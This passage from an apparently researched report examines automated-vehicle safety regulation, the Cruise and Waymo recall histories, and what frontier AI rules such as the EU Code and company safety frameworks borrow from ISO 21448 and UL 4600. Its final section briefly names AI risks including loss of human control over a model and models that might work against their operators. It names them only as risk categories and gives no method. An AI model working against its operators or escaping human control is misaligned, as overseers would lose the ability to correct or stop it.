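Mutual recognition means that a few authorities may do most of the assessing. Switzerland asked whether countries that only accept an approval also need the required expertise, and the United Kingdom answered that only the authority granting the approval does, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). Small countries therefore don't have to build their own teams of specialists, but one authority's poor assessment can put an unsafe vehicle on the roads of many countries.

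### From the first audit to reports from the road

To sell a car that drives itself on motorways, a manufacturer first needs a *safety management system*, meaning the policies, responsibilities and procedures it uses to manage safety from development until the last car is out of use. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes periodic independent audits of this system, both internal and external. An auditor might ask who can stop a release, or trace what happened after a test driver reported needless braking.

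The manufacturer then has to show that its test environments are credible. It must combine simulation, track tests and driving on public roads, and explain where the simulator's results stop being reliable. The January 2026 draft even called for the qualifications of individuals who work on the simulation tools, which the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers in the US, complained about in its comments.

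The next step is the safety case, which consists of claims, arguments and evidence. The manufacturer describes the operational design domain, including road types, speeds, weather and lighting, and argues that the remaining risk within it is reasonable. The manufacturer must also address some general driving requirements, such as that the car must detect and respond to relevant objects and must try to make a crash less severe if it cannot avoid one. None of these requirements contains a number. The draft also called for an independent review of the safety case, but the Alliance pointed out that it did not specify whether the reviewer could be an employee, which UL 4600 allows.

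The authority or assessor then audits the management system and assesses the test environments and the safety case. It may also run confirmatory tests, but these alone cannot establish that the car is safe. By the 3/n rule, passing 50 randomly chosen tests would only support the claim that the car fails in less than about 6% of such situations. The tests are more useful for checking the manufacturer's other evidence. If the simulator predicts that the car will stop in 31 m on a wet track but the car takes 38 m, the assessor has reason to doubt the simulator's results for thousands of other stops.

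After approval, the manufacturer must monitor its cars, investigate safety-relevant events, report them to the authorities and update its list of hazards. The cars must carry a device that records data about automated driving. Deciding which events to report is hard. The Alliance objected that one threshold in the draft, an injury needing "medical attention", might include someone who gets a bandage from a pharmacy. A higher threshold would help keep trivial reports from obscuring important ones, but if it is too high, regulators learn of a hazard only after serious injuries.

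Regulators also want warnings before a crash. The European Commission presented research on such indicators in October 2026, using a data set with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, where 0.5 is no better than chance. This means a randomly chosen crash would be rated riskier than a randomly chosen piece of normal driving about 88% of the time. The result is promising, but normal driving is so much more common than crashing that most alarms could still be false.

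### What would a competent and careful driver have done?

Under the general safety requirement, the system must perform "at least to the level of a competent and careful human driver". Draft guidance from July 2026, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, leaves manufacturers to explain how they determine and apply this level. They may use a reference driver, judge the car's behaviour, or combine several approaches, and none is preferred by default.

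A reference driver can be a simple calculation. Suppose another car cuts in front of the automated car at a constant speed 10 m/s slower. The formula for the delivery drone's stopping distance gives the gap needed to avoid a collision, with v as the difference in speed. If a competent driver takes 1 second to react and then brakes at 6 m/s², the gap is 10 + 8.3 = 18.3 m. An assessor can therefore fail a system that crashes after a cut-in at 20 m. At 15 m, the reference driver would also crash, at a closing speed of 6.3 m/s, so the system must at least not hit the other car any faster than that.

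This gives the assessor a clear limit for every combination of speed and gap, but the limit depends on which reference driver is chosen. If the reaction time is 0.75 seconds, the necessary gap falls to 15.8 m, so a system that crashes at 17 m passes with the first driver but fails with this faster-reacting one. The calculation also starts only when the other car cuts in, so the reference driver never slows down earlier, as a careful driver might after seeing the car drift towards the lane marking. Assessors can address this by judging behaviour, for instance by checking whether the automated car leaves more room beside a driver who is weaving.

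Crash statistics are another possible source of evidence, but the guidance calls for care in selecting and interpreting data on human drivers. Waymo's human benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers, so having 82% fewer injury crashes than that benchmark does not by itself meet this standard. If such drivers caused half of all injury crashes while driving 5% of the miles, the remaining drivers would have 1.98 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for all drivers, and Waymo's rate of 0.67 would still be 66% lower. A manufacturer seeking its first approval has no such record and has to rely on the other approaches.

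### Why the drafters did not write a fixed test

In March 2026, Japan's representative told the forum that the drafts rely more on the management system, the safety case and monitoring than on strict test methods with pass/fail criteria. The EU had already taken a similar approach in its 2022 rules for fully automated vehicles. According to a recital in those rules, these systems are so complex that manufacturers' documentation must supplement performance requirements and tests.

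A fixed test works well for many vehicle parts. Brakes that stop a car within a set distance on a test track will work in much the same way on other dry roads. But no short list of traffic situations represents driving as a whole. If regulators published such a list, a manufacturer could also train its learned components on those exact situations, and a pass would then be little evidence of how the car handles others.

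With a safety case, the manufacturer has to explain why its tests are enough for its particular system, and monitoring can later show that the explanation was wrong. But a safety case is much harder to assess than a stopping distance, which an assessor can measure with a track and an instrument. Assessors need to understand statistics, simulation and machine learning well enough to notice a missing scenario or an unjustified assumption of independence.

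### Can anyone assess such a case?

The engineering company HORIBA MIRA (2023) suggested that a regulator might find it impractical to scrutinise a full safety case, and described a process in which the regulator would receive a summary report instead. A summary makes the work manageable, but it can omit the details that matter most. For example, a summary of the SMIRK safety case might have reported only that the system passed, leaving out the mismatch between the written limit and the one the team tested. Assessors therefore need the right to see any of the underlying documents and enough time to read a sample of them.

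The Alliance argues that "no jurisdiction currently possesses the technical capacity" to assess safety cases in the depth that the draft called for. It also found that the draft had no deadline for a decision, no appeals process and no clear qualifications for auditors. The Alliance's members would benefit from lighter checks, but the gaps it identified are specific and could lead two authorities to treat the same car differently.

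The Alliance is also partly right that the draft's wording is vague. Manufacturers must cover "reasonably foreseeable" situations, but the draft did not specify how many scenarios are enough, which the Alliance says creates "an infinite test space". Another clause forbids the system from causing collisions, with no exception for obscured sensors or the physical limits of braking. The Alliance would prefer objective, scenario-based performance measures, but it also quotes the US regulator's admission that the data, methods and metrics for such standards do not exist yet. Until they do, regulators have to either judge manufacturers' safety arguments or let manufacturers assess their own safety.

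In September 2026, the UK, which had voted for Regulation No. 185, pointed to a more basic drafting problem. It listed requirements in the regulation that have no specific provisions for assessing them, and assessment provisions with no matching requirement. An authority could follow its instructions exactly and still leave a requirement unchecked.

### Revisions already under way

The forum's working party on automated vehicles approved a longer guidance document in September 2026. It could be adopted in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026). The guidance will help authorities interpret the rules but will not be binding. A separate series of workshops began on 15 October, where authorities and manufacturers can compare how they apply the rules.

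In November, seven parties, including China, the EU and the US, proposed at least two rounds of amendments. The last drafts would be due by January 2029, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The group in charge plans to start work in The Hague on 7 December 2026.

One item on its list is end-to-end driving, where a single model does the whole task. In October, Japan pointed out that investigators may be unable to reproduce such a model's decisions or find the root cause of an accident. A manufacturer also cannot give an end-to-end model separate requirements for perception and planning, as BMW and the developers of SMIRK did for their components. Japan proposed identifying the problems before considering whether these systems need their own requirements.

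Retraining is another difficulty. A UN working document on AI in vehicles, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, treats a retrained model as a new version of the system that developers must verify, validate and assess again. The Netherlands has proposed auditing how a company manages its AI, including its data and model changes, and says this would avoid re-approving each update. That would save a lot of work for a company that updates its software every few weeks, but nobody outside the company would check each update before release, so the authority would be relying on the company's own process to catch a bad one.

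### China adds mandatory tests

China published its own mandatory standard, GB 44721-2026, on 30 July 2026. It applies to new vehicle types from 1 July 2027 and to all types a year later. It covers Level 3 and Level 4 cars, buses and trucks but not automated parking, as Xinhua's *China unveils safety standard for autonomous driving systems* (2026) also reports.

The core requirements of China's mandatory standard closely follow the UN text. Manufacturers need a safety management system and a safety file, and the automated driving system must be at least as safe as a competent, attentive driver. SESEC's *China Issues First Mandatory Standard for L3/L4 Automated Driving System* describes three layers of checks: a review of the company, an audit of its safety file, and third-party tests in simulation, on a proving ground and on the road. China therefore requires the confirmatory tests that the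 GTR draft left optional for each country.

China also specifies details that the UN text leaves to the manufacturer. If the driver of a Level 3 car does not take over when asked, the car must be able to change lanes and should try to stop at the roadside without blocking traffic. It may stop in its lane if a severe failure makes reaching the roadside unsafe. It must switch on its hazard lights, and the system must stay off until someone restarts the vehicle.

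An assessor can test these rules directly, for example by ignoring a takeover request on a track and watching where the car stops. Clear rules also reduce the risk that two assessors reach different conclusions, but they fix one response in advance. A car can stop at the roadside as required and still block an ambulance, so the safety file has to cover situations the tests leave out.

According to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), a draft revision of China's road traffic law would require automated vehicles to pass another test before they enter the market, to check whether they obey traffic rules. Draft test methods went out for public comment in September. On 10 November, a Chinese standards committee also published six draft guidance documents on AI in vehicles, including one on testing end-to-end systems.

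### The United States voted yes but has no rule

The US helped lead the drafting of the GTR and voted for it, but has no federal safety standard specific to automated driving. In January 2026, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, asked in its *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) whether the draft's requirements were feasible and beneficial, whether they conflicted with existing US standards, and how they might affect innovation. NHTSA also explained that countries in the 1998 Agreement are expected to start a process for adopting all or part of a GTR, and to explain in writing if they find they cannot.

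Adopting the UN text as a US federal standard would be difficult. By law, such a standard must be objective, so that manufacturers can determine for themselves whether they comply. "Competent and careful" does not meet that requirement, and NHTSA has no authority to approve a safety case before a vehicle goes on sale. Sidley, an American law firm, thinks the US "almost certainly will not" turn the text into regulations.

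The Alliance supported the GTR's adoption but suggested that in the US, NHTSA could make the safety case a documentation requirement, separate from its performance standards, and audit companies' records without approving vehicles in advance. This would fit existing law and need fewer assessors, but auditors would find weak arguments only after vehicles were on the road. This approach would work best if NHTSA could audit early and quickly stop the use of an unsafe system.

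For now, NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance. It opened a year-long comment period on 31 July 2026, and the proposed chapters include safety management systems and safety cases. American companies that want to sell abroad may follow the UN rules anyway, since preparing one safety case for several markets is cheaper than preparing a new one for each.

### How a voluntary standard gains force

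A government can make a voluntary standard mandatory. China's mandatory GB 44721-2026 replaces a voluntary standard from 2024 (Xiao and Ge, 2026, *China Unveils First Mandatory Standards for L3, L4 Autonomous Driving*). Companies had time to work with the voluntary version first, so regulators could learn from their experience before making it law.

Governments often leave a technical document as it is and refer to it in a law. The EU has done this with UN vehicle regulations. In a proposal, the European Commission (2025) noted that one EU law had allowed it to replace more than 50 directives with the corresponding UN rules. China uses a similar method for the tests under GB 44721-2026, which rely on three separate standards for track, road and simulation testing. These standards are officially only recommended, but a manufacturer that wants its car approved cannot simply ignore them.

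A permit or contract can also make a standard binding on a particular company. A city might allow robotaxi trials only if the operator follows a certain industry standard, or a carmaker might require its camera supplier to follow ISO/PAS 8800. No law obliges the supplier to do so, but once it has signed the contract, failing to follow ISO/PAS 8800 is a breach.

Courts can give weight to a standard even if no law or contract mentions it. After a crash, a judge or jury may have to decide whether the manufacturer took reasonable care, and a recognised standard such as ISO 21448 is evidence of what careful engineers do. Following the standard does not guarantee a win, but a manufacturer that ignored it would have to explain why its own method was at least as good.

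Giving safety cases legal force can also make them less honest. The Alliance fears that American plaintiffs could obtain safety cases and use internal analyses as admissions, and it wants legal protection against this. The concern is reasonable, because a good safety case records doubts, and an engineer who expects a hostile lawyer to read them has a reason to record fewer. But complete secrecy would protect companies that knew about a danger and did nothing. A narrower rule could protect engineers' candid analysis while still letting courts see test results, crash data and what the company did about known hazards.

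## What happens when an unknown hazard appears after release?

Some hazards appear only once vehicles are on public roads, so developers need a procedure for handling them. ISO added one as clause 13 of ISO 21448 in the 2022 edition, and ISO/PAS 8800 has a counterpart in clause 14. ISO's free preview gives only the headings of clause 13, which cover topics to observe in the field and a process for evaluating and resolving problems. The headings in ISO's August 2024 draft of ISO/PAS 8800 are more detailed. They cover field data collection, risk evaluation, countermeasures, retraining, revalidation, reapproval and redeployment.

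### From a field report to a new release

Suppose cars with automatic emergency braking start braking hard beside a new kind of roadside billboard. The developer first has to notice the problem, for example by having each car upload a recording whenever it brakes hard and then detects nothing in its path.

The next step is to assess the risk. The earlier braking target allowed one needless braking event per 20,000 hours, so a fleet that drives 500,000 hours a month is allowed 25 a month. If the billboards alone cause 40, the risk is too high, even if nobody has been hit from behind yet.

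The developer can then restrict the function, change it, or do both. Switching off the braking function near the billboards takes hours, while a new version of the network takes weeks.

Retraining can create a new hazard while removing the old one. If engineers add thousands of billboard images labelled "no obstacle", the network may also learn to ignore other large flat rectangles, such as the back of a stationary lorry. Revalidation therefore has to cover billboards absent from the training data, scenarios the old version passed, and above all scenarios that resemble the new training images.

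Many companies then release the new version to a few cars first. This limits the damage from a common error but often misses a rare one. If an error occurs once in 2,000 days of driving by one car, a one-week trial with 100 cars has only a 30% chance of revealing it. In a fleet of 3,000 cars, the same error would occur about three times every two days.

### Measuring an assumption before it causes harm

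The draft of ISO/PAS 8800 also has a heading for periodic re-evaluation of the safety argument, which gives developers a reason to review the argument even when nothing has gone wrong. UL 4600 supports this review with *safety performance indicators*, which developers measure while the vehicles are in use. In slides on the standard, Fratrik and Nneji (2020) list three questions for these indicators: whether the system behaves safely, whether the safety case's assumptions are true, and whether field data look as expected.

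In an invented example, a robotaxi company's safety case for freeways estimates that a car meets an unannounced lane closure once every 20,000 miles, enters one in 1,000 of the closures it meets, and injures someone in one of every 200 entries. Multiplying these estimates gives one injury per 4 billion miles, which is within the company's limit of one per 2 billion miles for this hazard.

The fleet drives 2 million freeway miles a month, so it should meet about 100 closures. The company sets an alarm at 130. If closures were independent, the count would exceed that by chance in about one month in 600. In spring, the road authority starts a large repair programme and the count rises to 400. The expected injury rate is now one in a billion miles, twice what the company allows. The closure count shows the increased risk within a month, whereas the company would wait about 42 years on average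 for the first injury at 2 million miles a month.

The cars cannot supply this count on their own, because a car that fails to recognise a closure does not record one. The company needs a second source, such as the road authority's schedule or people who review video.

### Cruise: a car that moved after a crash

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the street and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped briefly. It then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet (6 m). Cruise commissioned the law firm Quinn Emanuel and the engineering firm Exponent to investigate, and published their reports in January 2024.

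Exponent found that the car had misclassified the frontal impact as a side impact. Cruise's cars were designed to pull over after some collisions so that they would not block traffic. If the car had classified this impact correctly, it would have stayed where it was.

This is an interpretation in the terms of ISO 21448, not a finding of either investigation. The triggering condition was a person trapped under the car after an impact that the software classified as a side collision. One functional insufficiency was the inaccurate collision detector. Another, arguably more important, was that the specification allowed the car to drive off after a collision without establishing where the person it had just detected was. A better collision detector would make the mistake rarer, but a rule against moving until the person is accounted for would protect them whatever the collision detector got wrong,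 as long as the car had detected the person.

Cruise designed its cars to pull over after some crashes, but the published findings do not establish whether its engineers had considered that a person might be underneath. Road testing would probably not have exposed this hazard. Cruise estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven about 5 million miles without a driver, which gives a 5% to 39% chance of seeing at least one. Engineers might have found the problem much sooner through error injection, by simulating a pedestrian collision, making the detector report the impact on the wrong side of the car, and watching what the car did next.

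Cruise employees had seen the dragging on the car's video by the next morning, and Quinn Emanuel found that more than 100 of them knew about it before Cruise met regulators that day. In those meetings, staff played the video, sometimes over a poor connection, but did not mention the dragging. Cruise's written report to NHTSA also left it out. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. Cruise later paid a $1.5 million penalty to NHTSA and a $500,000 criminal fine for the false report.

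About five weeks after the crash, Cruise recalled 950 cars to install software that would keep them stationary in such a case. Nobody knows whether the fix would have worked, because General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, before Cruise had resumed driverless service.

Cruise was already legally required to report crashes when it left out of its report that its car had dragged a pedestrian. The UN rules will require reporting in more countries, but a regulator that relies on the company's own summary can still be misled. In this case, access to the original recording would have been a better safeguard than requiring a more detailed report.

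### Waymo's recalls

Waymo's record is longer and far less severe. Its recalls rarely require taking the robotaxis to a garage, since Waymo owns the cars and can change their software or limit where they drive. It has often done so before filing the recall. The filings describe defects in ordinary language, so the triggering conditions and insufficiencies in this table are again an interpretation.

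| Problem | Triggering condition | Functional insufficiency | First known event | Fix or restriction in place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gates and chains | A barrier across the car's path | Poor detection of the barrier, or a poor response to it | 4 December 2022 | 26 December 2024 |
| School buses | A stopped bus that the car believes it is blocking | Getting out of the way takes priority over staying stopped | 22 September 2025 | 17 November 2025 |
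| Flooded roads | Deep water on a faster road | The car slows down but may not stop | 20 April 2026 | 20 April 2026 (restriction) |
| Freeway roadworks | Closed ramps, or cones around a closed lane | The car does not recognise the roadworks, or gives priority to avoiding other hazards | 11 April 2026 | 29 June 2026 |

Waymo knew about the hazard from gates and chains for much of the time. According to its account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), the company had already identified such collisions as an area for improvement when NHTSA opened an investigation in May 2024. NHTSA knew of seven collisions, and Waymo told it of nine more, the last on 11 December 2024. None caused an injury. Waymo presumably judged the risk low enough to keep driving while it worked on the software, but the filing contains no calculation that an outsider could check.

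On a road with a 40 mph limit, an empty Waymo car detected water that it might not be able to cross, and it slowed but kept driving. The same day, Waymo restricted operation at times and places with a higher risk of flooding, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). It was still developing the final remedy when it filed the report on 6 May. Restricting operation this way works only if engineers can predict where floods will occur, so it could fail if a pipe burst unexpectedly.

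### School buses: an update that changed an old feature

After a software release dated 20 August 2025, some Waymo cars stopped for a school bus and then drove on while its lights were still flashing. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces this to a feature that makes the cars avoid holding up buses and other priority vehicles. The feature had not caused this problem until the release changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. The software then classified some stopped cars as being in the bus's way. The report confirms Cummings's suspicion that an update was to blame, and it shows why revalidation has to include parts of the software that nobody has edited.

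Waymo's field monitoring picked up the first known case on 22 September, about a week after the release had reached most of the fleet. Police had not issued a citation for it, so this was the kind of early warning that the standards call for. Engineers traced the cause in October while investigating a rise in such events. A Waymo committee ordered an unscheduled fix on 30 October, and every car had it by 17 November. Diagnosis and the decision to order the fix took 38 of the 56 days between the first known case and the end of the rollout.

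Waymo could have kept its cars away from school buses in the meantime. Topka, the director of NHTSA's defects office, asked whether the company had stopped operating at the relevant times, as someone had already requested. Waymo's recall filing mentions no such restriction. By 14 November, police had issued 12 citations that Waymo attributes to this behaviour, but no collisions occurred.

The software fix did not stop Waymo's cars from illegally passing school buses. The Austin school district counted another violation on 1 December, two weeks after the last car had received the new software, according to CBT News' *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school bus passings in Texas*. In November 2026, NHTSA began examining whether the remedy had failed. Most of the violations came after Waymo said it had deployed the remedy, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving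 Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

One explanation is that Waymo fixed one cause and others remained. Its filing defines the defect narrowly, as driving off again after stopping or starting to stop. A car that never recognises the bus would break the same law for a different reason. A better test of the remedy would compare the share of stopped school buses that its cars pass illegally, whatever the cause, before and after the update.

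### Freeway closures: three remedies that did not hold

In April 2026, Waymo's cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned roadworks in Phoenix, once on 11 April and five times on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had introduced measures to make the cars more aware of closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day.

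According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo's new software recognised roadworks better, gave them higher priority and slowed the car when it might be in them. Waymo also improved its handling of planned closures and allowed more use of remote assistants. ISO 21448 covers remote assistance where it can lead to hazards, so this part of the remedy would need its own analysis. Freeway trips resumed on 25 June, before the last cars had received the software.

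The same kind of event happened again in autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that Waymo updated the software on 6 November to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes, and that three cars entered coned-off lanes three days later.

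| Remedy | Next known entries |
|---|---|
| Measures after the Phoenix events in April | Seven on 18 May |
| Software and operational changes in June | Eight between 1 October and 6 November |
| Software update on 6 November | Three on 9 November |

On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety". It cited repeated entries into active construction zones. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, also mentions a widely shared video of a Waymo car trying to pass police who were holding back traffic. Waymo then stopped freeway trips in all five operating areas where it had offered them, according to Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*.

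Waymo's recall filing of 19 November covers 4,488 cars, and at the end of the month the only remedy was to keep them off freeways. California's freeway restriction applies to Waymo's permits for both driverless testing and public service, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). While the restriction lasts, Waymo has to gather evidence for the next fix by other methods, such as simulation or cars with a test driver.

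None of the 11 autumn entries into closed lanes caused a collision or injury, so they would not have appeared in Waymo's crash rates. An indicator that counted such entries would have shown the problem from the first one. Waymo evidently had the data, since it listed the events in its filing, but the records do not show how many entries, if any, would have led it to stop freeway trips without the state's order.

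The quiet summer was weaker evidence than it may have looked. If the fleet met 100 closures a day, then by the 3/n rule Waymo would need 150 days, or 15,000 closures, without an entry to show with 95% confidence that its cars entered fewer than one in 5,000. Only 98 days passed between the return to freeways and 1 October. A company can set such a target before it resumes service, when it has less reason to settle for the evidence it already has.

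Even that calculation assumes that the entries are independent, and they clearly were not. The 13 entries of April and May happened on three days. Cars with the same software tend to make the same mistake at the same set of cones, so several cars can enter the same badly marked closure. The shared software also allows a defence that human drivers lack, because the company can reroute the other cars once the first has entered a closure. How many entries this would prevent depends on how far apart the cars are and how quickly someone notices the first entry.

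Waymo's other November recall concerned officers directing traffic. A car obeyed an officer's directions, then something temporarily blocked its view of the officer, and a collision followed. Claims Journal reports that Waymo completed the fix on 6 November, before filing the recall. This failure may be related to the Cruise crash, since in both cases the software seems to have mishandled a person who had just disappeared from view. If so, a developer that had studied Cruise's failure could have searched for related ones, such as mishandling a cyclist who passes behind a van.

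### What public records leave open

Waymo does not mention ISO 21448, ISO/PAS 8800 or UL 4600 in its filings on gates, school buses, floods and freeway roadworks. It may have followed some or all of them, or an internal method with similar steps. Neither the failed freeway remedies nor the quick response to flooding can therefore be attributed to the standards. To judge a standard, researchers would need to compare companies that followed it with similar ones that did not.

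The records also cover only problems serious or visible enough for a recall. They can make the feedback process look worse than it is, because hazards that engineers found and removed before anyone complained may never become public, or better than it is, because they omit hazards that the monitoring has missed.

The most important omission from the filings is how often cars handled the same situation correctly. The 11 known entries between 25 June and 9 November would be about one in 1,800 if Waymo's cars met 20,000 freeway closures in that period, but one in 18 if they met 200. A regulator would respond very differently to these two rates, and could find out which is closer by requiring companies to report how often their cars encounter a hazard as well as how often they fail.

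## What have frontier AI rules and developers already borrowed?

The term SOTIF has appeared in official reports on general-purpose AI since 2024. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) listed it among the engineering approaches that could help with risk assessment, but warned that practices from other industries are difficult to translate. The first full edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), called SOTIF "particularly relevant" because a model may operate correctly and still be dangerous in unforeseen circumstances.

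That is a good reason to borrow from ISO 21448, but the experts took only the idea. Their two-sentence passage doesn't mention triggering conditions, scenario areas or validation targets. It also describes SOTIF as evidence that a system is safe "when operating as intended", which leaves out the foreseeable misuse that ISO 21448 covers.

The risk management section of the next edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), lists tools more general than SOTIF, including safety cases, STPA and probabilistic risk assessment, but does not name SOTIF itself. It also notes that developers' safety frameworks typically contain no explicit numerical risk limits, unlike practice in aviation and nuclear power, and that there is no established way to check a developer's decision to accept a risk before release.

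*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* maps such departures from established practice without proposing solutions. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) criticises the first full edition from a system safety viewpoint. The experts had found that technical assessments often miss hazards because test conditions differ from the real world. According to the critique, this is unsurprising because technical measures are not usually meant to deal with context.

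### What the EU Code asks for

The EU has borrowed in more detail. Its AI Act places extra duties on developers of the most advanced general-purpose models, and a voluntary Code of Practice offers one way to comply. The European Commission released the Code on 10 July 2025, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. By December 2025, more than two dozen companies had signed it, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

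The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part on severe risks. Developers must always consider four such risks: large-scale cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of human control over a model, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They must also look for other severe risks.

Developers write *risk scenarios* for each risk. For a model that is good at programming, one scenario might be that criminals use it to break into a hospital's network. The Code calls for an "appropriate" number of scenarios in appropriate detail but includes no measure of coverage. Developers must also test the model in an open-ended way to find unexpected behaviour, which is the closest the Code comes to the search for unknown hazardous scenarios in ISO 21448.

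Developers then estimate the probability and severity of harm. They may use a word such as "moderate" instead of a number, and unlike Waymo's crash rates, such an estimate can't be tested against later experience.

The Code also requires acceptance criteria, which developers mostly express as *risk tiers*. Each tier must be measurable and defined at least partly by what the model can do, and at least one must lie beyond the model's present abilities. Developers must explain why staying within their criteria keeps the risk acceptable. If the risk is unacceptable, they may not proceed until they have reduced it.

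Developers must leave a safety margin when they apply the Code's criteria. Suppose a tier begins when a model completes 50% of a set of difficult hacking tasks, and a new model completes 38%. If earlier tests missed up to 8 percentage points of ability, and better tools could add 10 points after release, the developer should plan for 56%. That is above the threshold, so the model lacks the margin it needs even though its measured score is well below 50%. The Code lets the developer decide how large the margin should be.

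Before release, the developer sends the EU's AI Office a report that justifies accepting the risk and names the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. Naming these conditions resembles using safety performance indicators under UL 4600, except that the Code does not require a measurement for each condition. For its most capable models, the developer must generally update the report at least every six months.

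The report must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. This partly addresses the problem in the Cruise case, where regulators depended on the company's own account. But if 1% of a model's outputs show a problem, five random samples have about a 5% chance of including one of them. The AI Office would need about 300 samples for a 95% chance, so its right to ask for more is important.

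Evaluators from outside the company must test the model too. They must be financially and managerially independent of the developer, which is stricter than UL 4600, where the assessor can be an employee. A developer can skip outside testing only if the model is similar to one it has already shown to be safe enough, or if the developer searched early and found no qualified evaluators. In the second case, it must account for the added uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

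After release, developers must report serious incidents that their model caused or contributed to:

| Type of incident | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights | 15 days |

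The period starts when the developer learns that the model was involved. Within 60 days of resolving the incident, the developer must submit a final report that analyses the root cause and includes related patterns found in monitoring, such as data on near misses. Waymo's harmless entries into closed freeway lanes are comparable to these near misses.

The experts who led the chapter's drafting urged the Commission to expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people. Carmakers have likewise raised concerns about the capacity of vehicle authorities.

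### State laws and company frameworks

Two American states have made parts of this mandatory. California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and warn an authority within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. It also requires developers to publish safety plans, and to report incidents within 72 hours. The laws and the EU Code define incidents differently, so their deadlines are only roughly comparable. Neither state sets a numerical limit on the risk that may remain, and the EU Code leaves developers to write their own acceptance criteria.

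Much of what lawmakers borrowed came from AI companies rather than the car industry. Anthropic published the first frontier safety framework in September 2023, and 11 other companies followed. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes these frameworks as a foundation for SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU's rules.

The companies' frameworks rely on *capability thresholds*, which are levels of ability that call for a response. OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework 2 covers biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. A model reaches "High" if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must then add safeguards and security controls. It reaches "Critical" if it could open unprecedented routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must then halt further development until its protections meet a stricter standard.

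Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework 3.0, also from 2025, sets "critical capability levels" for misuse, AI research and models that might work against their operators. Alert thresholds give a warning before a model reaches these levels. The framework is closer to the industrial standards than OpenAI's because it refers to safety cases and begins to set criteria for accepting risk.

Anthropic's framework has changed the most. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July and was still current when Anthropic updated its policy page on 2 December. It contains recommendations for the whole industry, a roadmap of the company's own safety goals, and rules for publishing regular risk reports. GovAI thinks this approach, which began with version 3.0, is on balance more honest than keeping commitments the company would not follow. That may be true, but a commitment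 that a company can replace when it becomes inconvenient protects the public less than a regulator's condition for approval.

Version 3.2 strengthened the role of outside reviewers. Anthropic says that since April 2026 its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors, has been able to request an external review of a risk report and must approve the reviewers. Management therefore does not choose the reviewers alone, although the company still commissions them.

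### A threshold is not a limit on risk

A capability threshold determines when more protection is due. In the car standards, it most closely resembles the ASIL, the rating that determines how rigorously engineers must work, rather than an acceptance criterion, which determines how much risk may remain once the protection is in place. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) draws a similar comparison with safety integrity levels. Unlike an ASIL, which depends partly on how often people are exposed to a hazard, a capability threshold usually depends only on what the model can do.

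Suppose two companies' models cross the same cyber threshold, and both companies add filters that stop 99% of attempts to use the model for a serious attack. If one model receives 1,000 such attempts a year and the other 100,000, about 10 get past the first filter and 1,000 past the second. Both companies have met the requirements that apply at the threshold, but under an acceptance criterion of at most 50 unblocked attempts a year, only the first could release its model.

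The EU Code blurs the distinction by treating risk tiers as one kind of acceptance criterion. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, published a template for companies that want to follow the Code. In its example for cyber risk, a model falls in the "unacceptable" tier if it can carry out sophisticated attacks autonomously. But METR defines such a tier as unacceptable *without adequate safety measures*, so a developer still has to decide which measures are adequate. METR also states that it does not believe the template reduces risks to acceptable levels.

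Thresholds are practical because developers can test for a capability before anyone has been harmed. Estimating the remaining risk also requires knowing how many people will attempt an attack, how skilled they are and how well their targets are defended. The *International AI Safety Report* accepts thresholds for this reason but adds that "capability assessment is not a full risk assessment".

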